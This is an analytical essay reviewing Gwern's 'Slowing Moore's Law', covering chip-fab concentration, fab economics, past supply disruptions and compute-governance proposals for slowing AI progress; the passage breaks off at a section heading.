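# Gwern's "Slowing Moore's Law": chip factories as a point of control over AI progress

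## What the 2012 essay argued

*Slowing Moore's Law*, first published in March 2012, is an essay on whether governments could slow progress in computing by controlling chip factories. Gwern Branwen, its pseudonymous author, writes long, heavily sourced essays on technology, statistics and psychology. The idea was obscure at the time. Ten years later the United States began to restrict exports of AI chips to China, and researchers now write about "compute governance" (controlling chips and data centers to steer or limit AI development).

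Moore's law is the long-running trend in which the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years, making computing cheaper. The trend continues only as long as companies develop finer manufacturing processes and build new chip factories, called fabs, to use them.

Gwern connected this to a debate about two hypothetical routes to a machine as capable as a person, and thought that slower chips might change which came first. Whole brain emulation, also called an upload, would be a simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as the original did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and engineers would design "de novo" AGI from scratch, without copying a brain.

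Gwern has kept editing the page, which now includes incidents from as late as 2019, so its current wording sometimes differs from the 2012 version.

### The four claims

The argument runs in four steps:

1. Changes in Moore's law affect which software people can create, AI in particular, and when.
2. The chip industry is physically very centralized.
3. Its plants are highly vulnerable to states, though not to small groups such as terrorists.
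4. States can therefore steer Moore's law by acting on those plants.

The first step of the argument is close to common sense, since some programs are useless without a machine fast enough to run them. Gwern then describes the centralization of chip production using the image of a bow tie, borrowed from biology. Many skills, tools and materials flow into a few fabs, which form the knot, and chips flow out to every field of work. A leading-edge fab already cost billions of dollars in 2012, so many well-known chip companies only design chips and own no fabs. Fabs are also too large, and use too much power and water, to hide easily, so a government with inspectors or an air force could inspect or attack them.

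Gwern argues that the sixty or so years Moore's law had lasted by 2012 are little evidence of how it would hold up under attack, because nobody had tried to stop it. Governments had subsidized chip research during the Cold War and afterwards, and the main producing countries had not gone through a major war.

Gwern describes two ways of attacking Moore's Law. If all research ended, manufacturers could squeeze some further savings out of existing processes, but prices would soon level off. If research continued but the fabs were gone, the knowledge would be useless because people would make chips in small, expensive batches.

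All this concerns what states could do. Gwern was pessimistic from the start about whether they would want to and whether rival states would go along.

### Which kind of AI comes first

The original motive was a worry about emulated minds. Someone replying in Gwern's 2013 Hacker News thread, *Slowing Moore's Law*, quoted a paper to explain that such minds could be copied freely and run at high speed, so they might soon outnumber people, do almost any job more cheaply and push wages below subsistence. Anyone who feared this more than designed AGI would want designed AGI to arrive first.

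Gwern considered brain emulation a fairly straightforward engineering problem that needed a great deal of hardware. The estimates he cites run from 10^18 operations per second, for a coarse model of the brain's networks, to 10^43, for a simulation of individual molecules. If the trend at the time continued, the largest supercomputers would reach 10^18 by 2019 and 10^43 by 2111. Designed AGI might need as much computing power as an emulation if it were as inefficient as a brain, or far less if there were efficient algorithms that evolution had never found.

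Brain emulation arrives when hardware reaches the required level, assuming the brain scans are ready. Designed AGI arrives once somebody has found the right algorithms and there is hardware to run them. If algorithms are holding back designed AGI, slower chips delay only emulation. If hardware is holding back both, slower chips delay both, and the order may not change.

The size of the delay depends heavily on which estimate is right. If hardware progress had slowed to half its pace from 2012 onward, the low estimate would have moved from 2019 to 2026, and the high one from 2111 to about 2210.

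It was normal to assume that a designed AGI would need little hardware. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with AGI, also noted that uploading might take large amounts of computing power, whereas engineers might choose principles for an AGI that needed little of it. When Gwern posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum much concerned with AI risk, some commenters doubted that anyone could make use of this difference. One objected that successful attacks on fabs would more likely prevent both technologies than change which came first. Another thought uploading would lose the race anyway, since engineered machine intelligence was already widely used in industry and nobody could yet emulate a flatworm.

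Those two commenters look right in hindsight. AI came through neural networks, which engineers design and then train on data, and the training uses enormous amounts of compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. They also quote the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that breakthroughs have tended to come more from simple methods that can use additional compute than from knowledge that researchers build in by hand. Slowing hardware progress would therefore slow designed AI, which Gwern's hypothetical regulator wanted to speed up.

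The other half of the assumption has not held up well either. Sastry and colleagues mention a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon had announced. At peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, the cluster could perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly twenty times the low estimate for a brain, but no emulated human followed. Either the low estimate is wrong or something else is missing. In 2013, a Hacker News commenter suggested that the missing piece could be the imaging technology needed to scan a brain.

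The first of the four claims still holds despite this, and is if anything stronger, because AI turned out to depend on hardware more than Gwern's argument required. But his reason for caring about it no longer holds. Limiting chip supply looks like a way to slow AI in general, but a poor way to choose between kinds of AI.

### Better chips, more chips, and the chips already running

The title *Slowing Moore's Law* runs together three quantities that a government might try to limit. One is the quality of the newest chips, which is what Moore's law describes. Another is how many chips the fabs turn out in a year. The last is installed compute, the total computing power of the AI chips already in use. A simple piece of bookkeeping connects them:

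installed compute next year = (1 − r) × installed compute now + n × q

Here r is the share of computing power that owners retire each year, n is the number of new chips, and q is the computing power of each new chip.

In an invented example, 100 units of compute are installed, new chips add 50 units a year, and a tenth of the stock is retired annually. If chip design froze, so that q never rose again, but the fabs kept producing as before, installed compute would still grow to 140 units after one year and 176 after two. If every fab closed instead, it would fall to 90 and then 81, so even the harshest measure would leave most of the existing machines running for years.

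Gwern's two approaches, ending research and removing fabs, correspond to q and n. He does not discuss the installed stock, understandably, since the essay predates warehouses full of AI chips, but that stock matters a good deal now. Sastry and colleagues note that one of their own proposals, in which governments would buy up new AI chips and release them slowly, would slow progress without reversing it, because it would not affect access to existing compute.

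Little of AI's growth came from Moore's law in the strict sense. In the figures above, training compute grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Over the same period, the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled every two to two and a half years, or grew roughly 40- to 90-fold in total. The remaining factor of several million came mostly from spending more money on more chips. This arithmetic is rough because it treats very different machines as comparable. Still, a regulator who froze only chip quality in 2010 would not have affected the larger source of growth.

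### What Gwern did not argue, and how readers took it

Gwern does not recommend slowing Moore's law. He writes that recommending it would require a very solid case, "a case I cannot make nor will make here," and he lists reasons against it. Restricting chips would in effect set a minimum price on processing power, which would hurt makers of cheap embedded processors and buyers in poor countries. Many businesses had planned on Moore's law holding for another decade or more. Slower economic growth also causes deaths by leaving more people in poverty.

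Gwern also rejects terrorism as both ineffective and wrongheaded. On Hacker News, he played down the essay's motive, saying that roughly 100 of its 7,900 words were about emulation. He wrote, "I care very little for the 'why'", and said that an investor in Intel wondering what might sink the stock could have written nearly the same piece.

The LessWrong post drew 89 comments, and several people took it as support for terrorism. One said he was leaving the site over it, and apparently did. Another reader later asked for a rewrite, arguing that people saw the word "attacks" in the summary, thought of terrorists and stopped reading before the passage that ruled them out. Gwern agreed and edited the summary to say early on that terrorism would not work. He also retitled the essay, reworked the introduction and deleted the LessWrong copy so that people would have to read the current version. He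 suggested that the site might be better off without anyone as careless as the reader who had left.

Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Comments that quote the early text preserve some of its wording. The summary used to end by saying that "attacks on chip fabs" could delay brain emulation, but it now says "global regulation of chip fabs". Another sentence now discusses what some organization, such as a world government, might do about chip research. It originally said "we", and the options included to "actively sabotage it". When a commenter asked whether Gwern was suggesting that people attack fabs, the reply began with "Maybe" and invited the commenter to work out the expected value. None of this is an endorsement of terrorism, and the attackers Gwern had in mind were states. But the complaints are part of the reason the page now reads as detached policy analysis.

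A commenter called "see" made the better objection, arguing that the main producers would most likely never agree to slow chip development because, as with cuts in carbon emissions, every country that signed up would put itself at an immediate disadvantage. Gwern replied with a comparison to nuclear weapons, but he and the commenter disagreed less about the politics than the exchange suggests. The next year, he told Hacker News readers that he "absolutely" agreed that no government would do so much damage to its own economy to avoid a speculative risk.

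### Before and after

Anthony Berglas had this idea before Gwern. His essay *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren*, in drafts dated 2009 to 2012, proposed a moratorium on faster computers that would make it illegal to build the chips and so deprive AI of computing power. He reasoned that a small team of clever programmers anywhere might take the last step to AI, whereas making chips requires large investments, many specialties and very precise machinery. Gwern says in a footnote that he found Berglas's essay only after writing his own.

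Berglas wanted to stop AGI altogether, and he proposed stronger measures than Gwern did. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he would have reduced the power of new processors and destroyed existing ones, which Gwern's proposal left out. They add that Berglas no longer thinks it possible to restrict hardware effectively or to prevent AGI. They give no reasons, so it is hard to know how much weight his change of mind deserves.

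Gwern's influence is easiest to document in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which cites the essay for the claim that Moore's law rests on a few expensive, centralized factories that regulators could easily target and nobody could build in secret. The citation appears in a section on giving up AGI, although the essay's hypothetical regulator was trying to improve AGI's chances. Within three years, then, academic readers were discussing the mechanism apart from its original purpose. Sotala and Yampolskiy dismiss all such proposals as not viable, because no general-purpose technology comparable to AGI has ever been given up for good. That is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a delay, which is all that Gwern was discussing.

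The 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues covers many of the same topics as Gwern's essay, but with different aims. They give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms: large AI data centers are easy to detect, a chip's owner can exclude others from using it, computing power is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. Gwern makes the last point in full and applies a version of the first to chip factories. He barely mentions the other two because he was not trying to decide who should have the chips.

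| | Gwern | Sastry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Change the order in which emulation and AGI arrive | See who is building AI, direct resources, enforce rules |
| Point of control | Fabs | Fabs, chips, data centers and cloud providers |
| Chips affected | Leading-edge processors in general | Data-center AI chips |
| Chips already in use | Not discussed | Reporting, monitoring and limits on access |
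| Means | Withheld subsidies, regulation, penalties up to military force | Mostly registries, reporting rules and allocation; also production quotas and government purchases |
| Is slowing desirable? | Declines to argue it | Leaves it open |

Slowing AI as a whole is only one of twelve mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues consider. Its crude version is a legal cap on how much AI compute manufacturers may produce each year. Sastry and colleagues list drawbacks similar to Gwern's: higher prices, harm to buyers who can barely afford compute, and less investment in chipmaking.

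They improve on the essay most in their choice of which chips to regulate. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and about three in every million chips of all kinds. A rule limited to those chips would spare the embedded processors and cheap computers that worried Gwern. He could hardly have made that distinction in 2012, when AI chips were not yet a separate product worth regulating.

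The paper shows no sign of a debt to Gwern. Sastry and colleagues name Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to highlight the role of compute in AI governance, and their reference list has no entry under Branwen or Berglas. Some of them may have read the essay, which drew about 7,500 views on Gwern's own site within its first year. Citations suggest that the essay influenced a survey, which rejected it. The essay also anticipated compute governance, but the citations don't show that it contributed to the field.

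## Why so few factories make the most advanced chips

Gwern's argument works only if chip production has to stay in a few places. If big fabs made chips only slightly more cheaply than small ones, a government that shut the big ones would scatter production among many small plants, which are harder to watch. Gwern raises this objection and answers that the economies of scale in chipmaking are "particularly brutal", so a move to small plants would raise prices and slow progress, which is what his hypothetical regulator wants.

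### How a fab pays for itself

A fab makes chips on wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips. The cost of one finished wafer is roughly:

cost per wafer = F / N + v

F is what the plant costs its owner each year, N is the number of wafers it makes that year, and v is the cost of materials, power and labor per wafer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant costs $20 billion and the owner has five years to earn that back, so F is $4 billion. If v is $3,000, each wafer costs $11,000 when the plant makes 500,000 a year and $19,000 when it makes half that many. The owner of a half-empty fab can therefore lose money at prices that give a busier competitor a comfortable profit.

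Even a tiny fab is expensive, because it needs at least one of every machine. A single lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, cost $40 million in 2009. Low wages don't cut costs much. Brown and Linden, whose 2005 study Gwern quotes, put labor at 16% of costs in older American fabs and under 10% in newer ones.

Chip designers also have a large fixed cost. In 2012, a consultant forecast that designing a complex 14-nanometer chip would cost $200 million to $500 million. (Chipmakers name each generation of their process in nanometers. The number once measured the smallest feature on the chip and is now mostly a label.) A $500 million design adds $500 to the cost of each chip if the company sells a million, and $5 if it sells 100 million. Only products that sell in very large numbers or at very high prices can justify the newest process.

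Unit costs also tend to fall as a producer's cumulative output grows, a pattern called the experience curve. In its usual form, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage. If the cut were 20 percent, a company that had made eight times as many chips as its rival (three doublings) would have costs about half as high (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Gwern cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues that found such curves for some sixty technologies. He also describes how the builders of an early computer at Princeton in the 1940s chose a cheap mass-market vacuum tube, the 6J6, for more than half of its 3,474 tubes. They had learned that expensive tubes sold as long-lasting often failed more than ordinary ones from larger production runs.

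The same effect appears in the accounts of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others). On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's finance chief said the new 2-nanometer process would lower gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) by three to four percentage points in the second half of the year, while output increased.

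Those accounts also show a weakness in Gwern's reasoning. A company can apply what it learned in one plant to the next, so experience curves explain the small number of companies better than the small number of locations. TSMC expects its plants outside Taiwan to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later, which it can afford with a margin of about 67%.

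One badly timed fab can do lasting damage to a company with less money. AMD, then Intel's main competitor in PC processors, built a plant in Dresden around 2000 with borrowed money. A former executive thought AMD had started building at least a year too early and never recovered from the debt. AMD later gave up its fabs and now has TSMC make its leading-edge chips. Many other companies made the same choice. A 2012 presentation that Gwern cites counted 20 manufacturers at the 130-nanometer generation, which was long outdated by then, and five at 22/20 nanometers. Only three companies now compete to make leading-edge processors for outside customers: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

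### How fast fab costs have risen

Moore's second law, also called Rock's law after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the claim that the cost of a new fab doubles every few years. Rock put the doubling time at four years, while the investor Steve Jurvetson put it at three in 2004. Gwern's page lists enough fab prices to check the claim.

| Year | Cost of a new fab, in dollars of that year |
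|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.5 billion |
| 2004 | $2 billion |
| 2007 | $3 billion |
| 2010 | $5 billion |
| 2012 | more than $9.3 billion (TSMC's Fab 15) |
| 2028 | more than $32 billion (TSMC's "1nm" generation; a later addition to the page) |

From 1998 to 2010, the price of a factory doubled about every seven years (12 × ln 2 / ln(5/1.5)). Ending at Fab 15 instead shortens the doubling time to a little over five years. Neither is close to three or four years, and adjusting for inflation would make the rise slower still.

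Gwern quotes Philip Ross, who disputed Rock's law in 2003. Ross wrote that, by that law, fabs should have cost $5 billion in the late 1990s and $10 billion by 2003, but the research firm VLSI Research put the actual cost at $2 billion in both periods. Equipment makers had instead raised output, from about 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s to 40 or 50. Ross added that the price of a fab was the wrong thing to worry about, since a $100 billion plant would be good business if its transistors were cheap enough and somebody could raise the money.

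Ross and the believers in Rock's law were partly describing different years. Fab costs barely changed between 1998 and 2004, then doubled about every four and a half years until 2010. Since Fab 15 they have risen more slowly, doubling about every nine years if the 2028 estimate is right. If the cost of a fab had doubled every three years from Jurvetson's $3 billion in 2004, a new one would cost nearly $500 billion today.

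These doubling times are all rough, because some of the prices are estimates made before construction and companies differ in what they count as one fab. The page also mentions a TSMC plant projected at $26 billion in 2015 and another at $20 billion in 2017, which would make prices look almost flat since then.

### Concentration in 2026

TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on TSMC for AI chips. Most of its leading-edge production is still in Taiwan, so a war there would threaten much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

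Gwern identified the fabs as the narrow point in the chip supply chain, but parts of the chain on either side are about as narrow. Chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that produce it. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy from ASML. When ASML announced plans in July 2026 to build more of these machines, an analyst asked TSMC whether competitors might get the additional ones. A government that wanted to limit the number of new leading-edge fabs could therefore start with ASML.

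Memory production is also concentrated in a few companies. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of several memory chips stacked so that data can move quickly. CNAS counts three main producers of memory (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron), down from more than 20 in the 1990s. Repeated cycles of shortage and overbuilding bankrupted many of the rest. High-bandwidth memory also takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so producing more of it leaves less memory for phones and laptops.

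Finally, nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's method, CoWoS, to join the processor and memory in one package. CNAS reported in May 2026 that the supply of this packaging was "tight but easing". Two months later, C. C. Wei, who runs TSMC, said packaging was in such short supply that it limited his customers' growth. He said he welcomed a competing method from Intel because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

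### New fabs outside Taiwan

In 2012, the most advanced chips were made at a few sites in a few countries. That is changing, mostly because TSMC is building abroad. Its first Arizona fab now makes 4-nanometer chips. In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned investment there by $100 billion, to $265 billion, with the new money going to packaging and to 2-nanometer and later processes. It is also adding 3-nanometer fabs in Arizona, Japan and Taiwan. Its existing Japanese plant and the one in Germany matter less to AI, since they serve products such as image sensors and cars.

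Taiwan will still get most of TSMC's new plants. The company plans to build 13 fabs there over the next several years and five or six elsewhere, according to 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a report on TSMC's October results for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Customers had booked all of a fourth Arizona fab before construction began, CNAS notes, so the American plants are adding to Taiwan's output more than replacing it.

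Production is spreading to more countries much faster than to more companies. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chipmaking project, TeraFab, and have discussed working with TSMC. 郑 reports that Wei would agree only if TSMC runs the plant. On the July call, Wei said that a new process takes about five years to develop and bring to mass production, and that choosing a chipmaker is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". He has an obvious interest in telling customers this. But government money and determined competitors have not yet produced a second TSMC, which is good evidence for Gwern's claim that the concentration is hard to undo.

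### Three economic forecasts

Gwern thought it "not impossible" that a single leading-edge fab would cost more than $100 billion, after inflation, sometime in the 2020s or 2030s. That was a reasonable extrapolation in 2012, since a doubling every five to seven years from Fab 15's $9.3 billion reaches $100 billion between 2030 and 2036, before inflation. The Arizona campus has passed that figure, but it contains many plants. Before the latest increase, the plan was six fabs for $165 billion, or about $27 billion each. The extra $100 billion is for "four or more", or at most $25 billion each. These averages are crude because packaging plants cost less than fabs that make processors. Even so, a $100 billion fab looks impossible in the 2020s, and one in the 2030s would require costs to rise faster than they have since 2012.

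He was further off about financial fragility. He doubted that chip foundry companies could survive losing one or two fabs, and expected them to be weaker still after "another cost doubling or two". TSMC's revenue was about $14 billion in 2010, so a $5 billion fab equaled more than four months of sales. Its revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone and should reach about $176 billion for the full year if the fourth quarter matches its forecast, so a $30 billion fab now equals about two months of sales. Times of Oman's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) reports a quarterly profit nearly large enough to pay for one. The company also held $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June.

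The commenter "see", an early critic of the essay, had the better theory. He argued that the size of existing companies hardly matters, because even if a destroyed fab bankrupted its owner, new investors would build another as long as they expected a good return. He thought only repeated attacks would scare them away. Gwern's worry did fit the weaker companies, though. GlobalFoundries, whose 2010 revenue was $3.5 billion, gave up on leading-edge processes in 2018, and Intel has needed help from the US government.

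The third forecast was that Moore's law might end for economic reasons between 2015 and 2025. Gwern took the dates from a 2011 paper by Rupp and Selberherr, but he overstated their prediction when he wrote that such models "put the shutdown" in those years. Rupp and Selberherr predicted only slower growth. In their model, fab costs rise freely until one fab costs a fixed share of world output. After that, those costs can grow only as fast as the world economy. The slowdown starts in 2015 if the limit is 0.01% of world output, and in 2025 if it is 0.03%.

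The higher limit, 0.03% of world output, has held up surprisingly well. World output is now about $115 trillion a year, which puts the limit at about $35 billion, close to what TSMC's next fabs will cost. Progress has also slowed. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometer chips in late 2025 and plans to follow with a process called A14 in 2028. TSMC says A14 will fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area, whereas doubling every two years would mean about 180% more over three years. So Moore's law in the strict sense has faded at roughly the time the model implied, although physical limits may be as much the cause as money. Investment has not declined, however. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and more in later years.

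### What buyers would pay

The best economic argument in the comments on Gwern's essay came from Dmytry, who thought fabs were "amazingly cheap" at a few billion dollars each. He argued that margins were thin only because many companies made chips, and that if the alternatives disappeared, more than half of customers would pay over twice as much. He said he would pay ten times as much himself, though he would buy less often. He also argued that because a small part of the population holds most of the wealth, the luxury market alone could support the industry and its progress.

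Gwern replied that he could not pay ten times as much, and that such an increase would be catastrophic for data centers, where energy already dominated costs. The most expensive Intel processor he could find at Newegg, an online electronics shop, was $1,050, which suggested that even the keenest buyers would pay only about $1,000. Dmytry answered that cheaper chips were holding that price down. He also noted that the energy argument supported the opposite conclusion, because if processors are a small part of a data center's costs, a higher chip price raises the total by much less.

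AI has proved Dmytry right about the top of the market. The $1,000 ceiling applied to people buying parts for PCs. Nvidia's data-center chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply. CNAS reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly for AI. Computing power normally gets cheaper with age, but renting an H100, which Nvidia introduced in the early 2020s, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier.

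Gwern's argument is stronger lower down the market. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. Those are real losses, but they are small compared with the price increases, partly because memory is only one component of a phone. Wei's answer to an analyst who asked why TSMC did not charge more also supports Gwern. He said customers could not survive a sudden increase to four or five times the current price. That may be true of phone makers, but it is less convincing for AI companies. They pay for memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit as well as the wafer, so a fivefold wafer price would raise the price of a finished chip by far less than five times.

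Neither man anticipated that buyers with almost unlimited money would be unable to get enough chips. TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off the AI boom. They remembered the pandemic, when customers placed duplicate orders and left them with idle capacity, which can ruin a company with huge fixed costs. Wei still discounts what customers tell him: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." By late 2025 he estimated demand at about three times what TSMC could make. TSMC was running its 3-nanometer lines beyond their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance, and it reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more.

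A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. In April 2026 Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, but 郑 reports that by October Wei could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow. The rich buyers Dmytry describes would pay to replace lost fabs, but they would have to wait for them to be built. For anyone hoping to slow AI through its factories, those buyers therefore matter less in the first few years than Dmytry supposed.

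## What happens when chip factories stop

Nobody has closed the world's leading fabs, so estimates of the consequences have to start from smaller losses. Gwern concluded from several accidents in the electronics industry that "progress is fragile."

### Two shocks to the memory market

In July 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. One account put the plant's share at 60%, another at over 90%. Speculators rushed to buy memory. In four weeks, the average price on the spot market, where buyers without long-term contracts shop, rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte. Memory stayed scarce until the end of 1995.

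Jim Handy, an industry analyst whom Gwern quotes, thought the explosion mattered less than those dates suggest. He said a shortage had already begun, other factors prolonged it, and the industry found plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week. His argument is convincing, because the loss of a resin that manufacturers could replace in a week can't explain a shortage that lasted two and a half years. The explosion is better evidence of how much panic can raise prices when supply is already tight, as it is for AI chips today.

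The other case is a 0.07-second power dip at Toshiba's Yokkaichi plant in December 2010. The plant took two days to return to full operation. Toshiba warned that its shipments of flash memory, the kind used in phones, might fall by as much as 20% over the next two months. Michael Yang, an analyst at iSuppli, calculated that this would cut world shipments by 7.5%. Both figures were forecasts, though Gwern reports them as actual losses, and another analyst, Dan Hutcheson, called Toshiba's estimate a worst case. Yang put the impact on the whole year at "nothing", while an analyst at Barclays expected a loss of 3% to 5%. iSuppli also expected flash shipments to grow 70% in 2011, so even a 5% loss would have set the industry back only about a month.

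The damage also depends on whether buyers have another supplier. In 2000, a fire at a Philips chip plant in New Mexico lasted less than ten minutes but delayed deliveries for weeks. Nokia acted quickly when it learned how long the delay would be. Ericsson had no backup plan and lost about half a billion dollars. Companies that buy AI chips today are mostly in Ericsson's position because they have no comparable alternative to TSMC.

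### The Thailand floods

The October 2011 floods are the essay's main test, because Gwern made numerical forecasts and later published the results. They hit a region with about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December, but others stayed shut until about March 2012, and shipments did not recover until September.

Kryder's law is the hard-drive version of Moore's law, and Gwern took it to mean that the price of storage halves every 12 months. In March 2011, he bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51, or about 29 gigabytes per dollar. A year later, about $50 should have bought three terabytes, but the cheapest drive of that size cost $200. By August 2012, the price had fallen to $150, or 20 gigabytes per dollar. Gwern's forecasts started from that price and assumed that it would fall at the old rate without returning to the earlier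 trend.

| | Gwern's forecast (gigabytes per dollar) | Result | Forecast with a slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.55 | 22.34 | 24 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23.25 | 27 |
| March 2014 | 53.57 | 30 | 32 |
| August 2014 | 78.95 | 33 | 36 |

The last column replaces Gwern's rate with one from Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, before the floods, or by half every 2.3 years. That slower trend comes close to the actual results. So Gwern's forecasts failed mostly because he expected prices to fall too fast, and the slow progress after August 2012 may have had little to do with the floods.

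However, the floods did set prices back. A dollar bought 29 gigabytes in March 2011 and, at Backblaze's rate, would have bought about 82 by August 2014. It actually bought 33, or 40% of trend, almost two years after shipments had recovered. Backblaze's costs did not return to their September 2011 low until September 2013. These comparisons are rough because they mix one shopper's cheapest drives with a company's average costs. The LessWrong commenter "see" had argued in 2012 that there was no reason yet to expect 2013 prices to be above the old trend, but Gwern was right on that point.

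The gap outlasted the factory closures, so the closures can't explain why it persisted. Mergers probably explain part of it. Before the floods, Seagate and Western Digital had agreed to buy large rivals, and those deals left the industry with three manufacturers and less reason to cut prices. Long-term contracts also kept prices high, and customers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. Backblaze's costs fell only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017. A flood is unlikely to slow progress more in the fifth year after it than in the second, so this later slowdown suggests that the technology was running out of easy improvements.

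Most likely, the floods raised hard drive prices for about two years, and mergers and an existing slowdown caused most of the remaining effect on prices. Gwern replies that every industry has peculiarities like these, and outsiders can't know which will matter until a disruption happens. That is true, but it also means that nobody can use hard drive prices to estimate the size of a chip disruption.

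### Earthquakes in Taiwan and an explosion in Israel

Leading-edge fabs have done better in recent accidents. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake hit Taiwan on April 3, 2024, TSMC recovered more than 70% of its equipment within 10 hours, according to Chen and Lin in the trade publication DIGITIMES. TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reports that all of TSMC's fabs were back to normal within three days. TSMC (2024) reported a loss after insurance of about $92 million, less than half a percent of that quarter's revenue, which rose 13.6% from the previous quarter. Hutcheson, in *Taiwan’s Earthquake*, found no measurable impact and credited decades of preparation.

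Earthquakes in January 2025 cost TSMC NT$5.3 billion, according to its *2024 Annual Report*, compared with about NT$3 billion in April 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* put the number of affected wafers at 10,000 to 20,000, at most about half a day of the company's output.

Intel had a more serious accident in October 2026. An explosion during a delivery to its Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killed two workers and closed the plant for two weeks. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) calls the damage the worst documented at any Intel factory. Intel expects the explosion to cost about $300 million in the fourth quarter, or around 2% of revenue. According to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*, the total will be about $600 million, because Intel will also ship fewer server chips in early 2027.

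In all these cases the company kept its buildings, most of its machines and nearly all its staff. The accidents suggest that a modern fab recovers quickly from an interruption, but they are weak evidence about the effects of losing one altogether.

### When owners would stop rebuilding

If only repeated attacks would scare investors away, we can estimate how often they would have to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fab earns 20% a year and investors want at least 12%. If p is the yearly chance of losing the whole uninsured investment, their expected return falls to 12% when (1 − p) × 1.20 = 1.12, so p is about 7%. Investors would therefore keep building unless they expected to lose each fab at least once every 15 years or so.

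*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within a decade, or roughly 1% a year. TSMC still plans to build most of its new fabs there. One possible reason is that it expects governments to protect it.

### Why terrorists would fail

Gwern thought only states could keep up that kind of pressure. Fabs are large and isolated, and guards cost almost nothing compared with the plant. Owners would also take more precautions after a first attack, and the most expensive one Gwern prices would add about 2% to the cost of a $20 billion fab. At best, he thought, a group might reach plants in one country and its neighbors. The industry would then rebuild elsewhere and expand its surviving fabs, so the delay would last years rather than decades.

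His other reasons concern the terrorists themselves, whose groups keep changing their aims, refuse compromises and achieve their goals only a few percent of the time. Even a successful campaign would only keep chips from getting faster, which is not much to offer recruits. Gwern also mentions the unilateralist's curse: when many people separately decide whether to do something drastic, the one who acts is often the one who has misjudged the situation most.

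States have armed forces, international influence and institutions that can follow a policy for decades. They can also close a fab by law without damaging it. But Gwern was nearly certain that no state would attack fabs to delay AGI.

### Hidden and hardened fabs

Bans often drive production underground, as they did with drugs, but chip factories would be harder to hide. Illegal drug labs are usually small and fairly simple, whereas one Intel fab has 400,000 square feet of cleanrooms and another plant uses 55 to 65 megawatts of power. Gwern points out that even counterfeit electronics come from ordinary factories, which run extra shifts or have the approval of local officials.

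*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, also concludes that the AI chip supply chain would be hard to copy in secret. Most AI chips are made with a family of TSMC processes that probably only two or three plants support. China's emerging domestic supply chain, which the commentary mentions, is a serious exception because a government that wants its own fabs can build them openly.

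A state could instead build a fab underground to protect it from attack. Norwegian experience with power stations and waste treatment plants suggests that ordinary underground construction adds about 25% to the cost. Protection against a major air force would add more than 500%, judging by the US military's bunker at Cheyenne Mountain. Gwern puts these increases at $5 billion and $125 billion, which he says are based on TSMC's Fab 15. But that plant cost $9.3 billion, and his figures match a fab costing $20 billion to $25 billion, which is close to today's price. A buried fab would still depend on suppliers above ground.

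### A year without new AI chips

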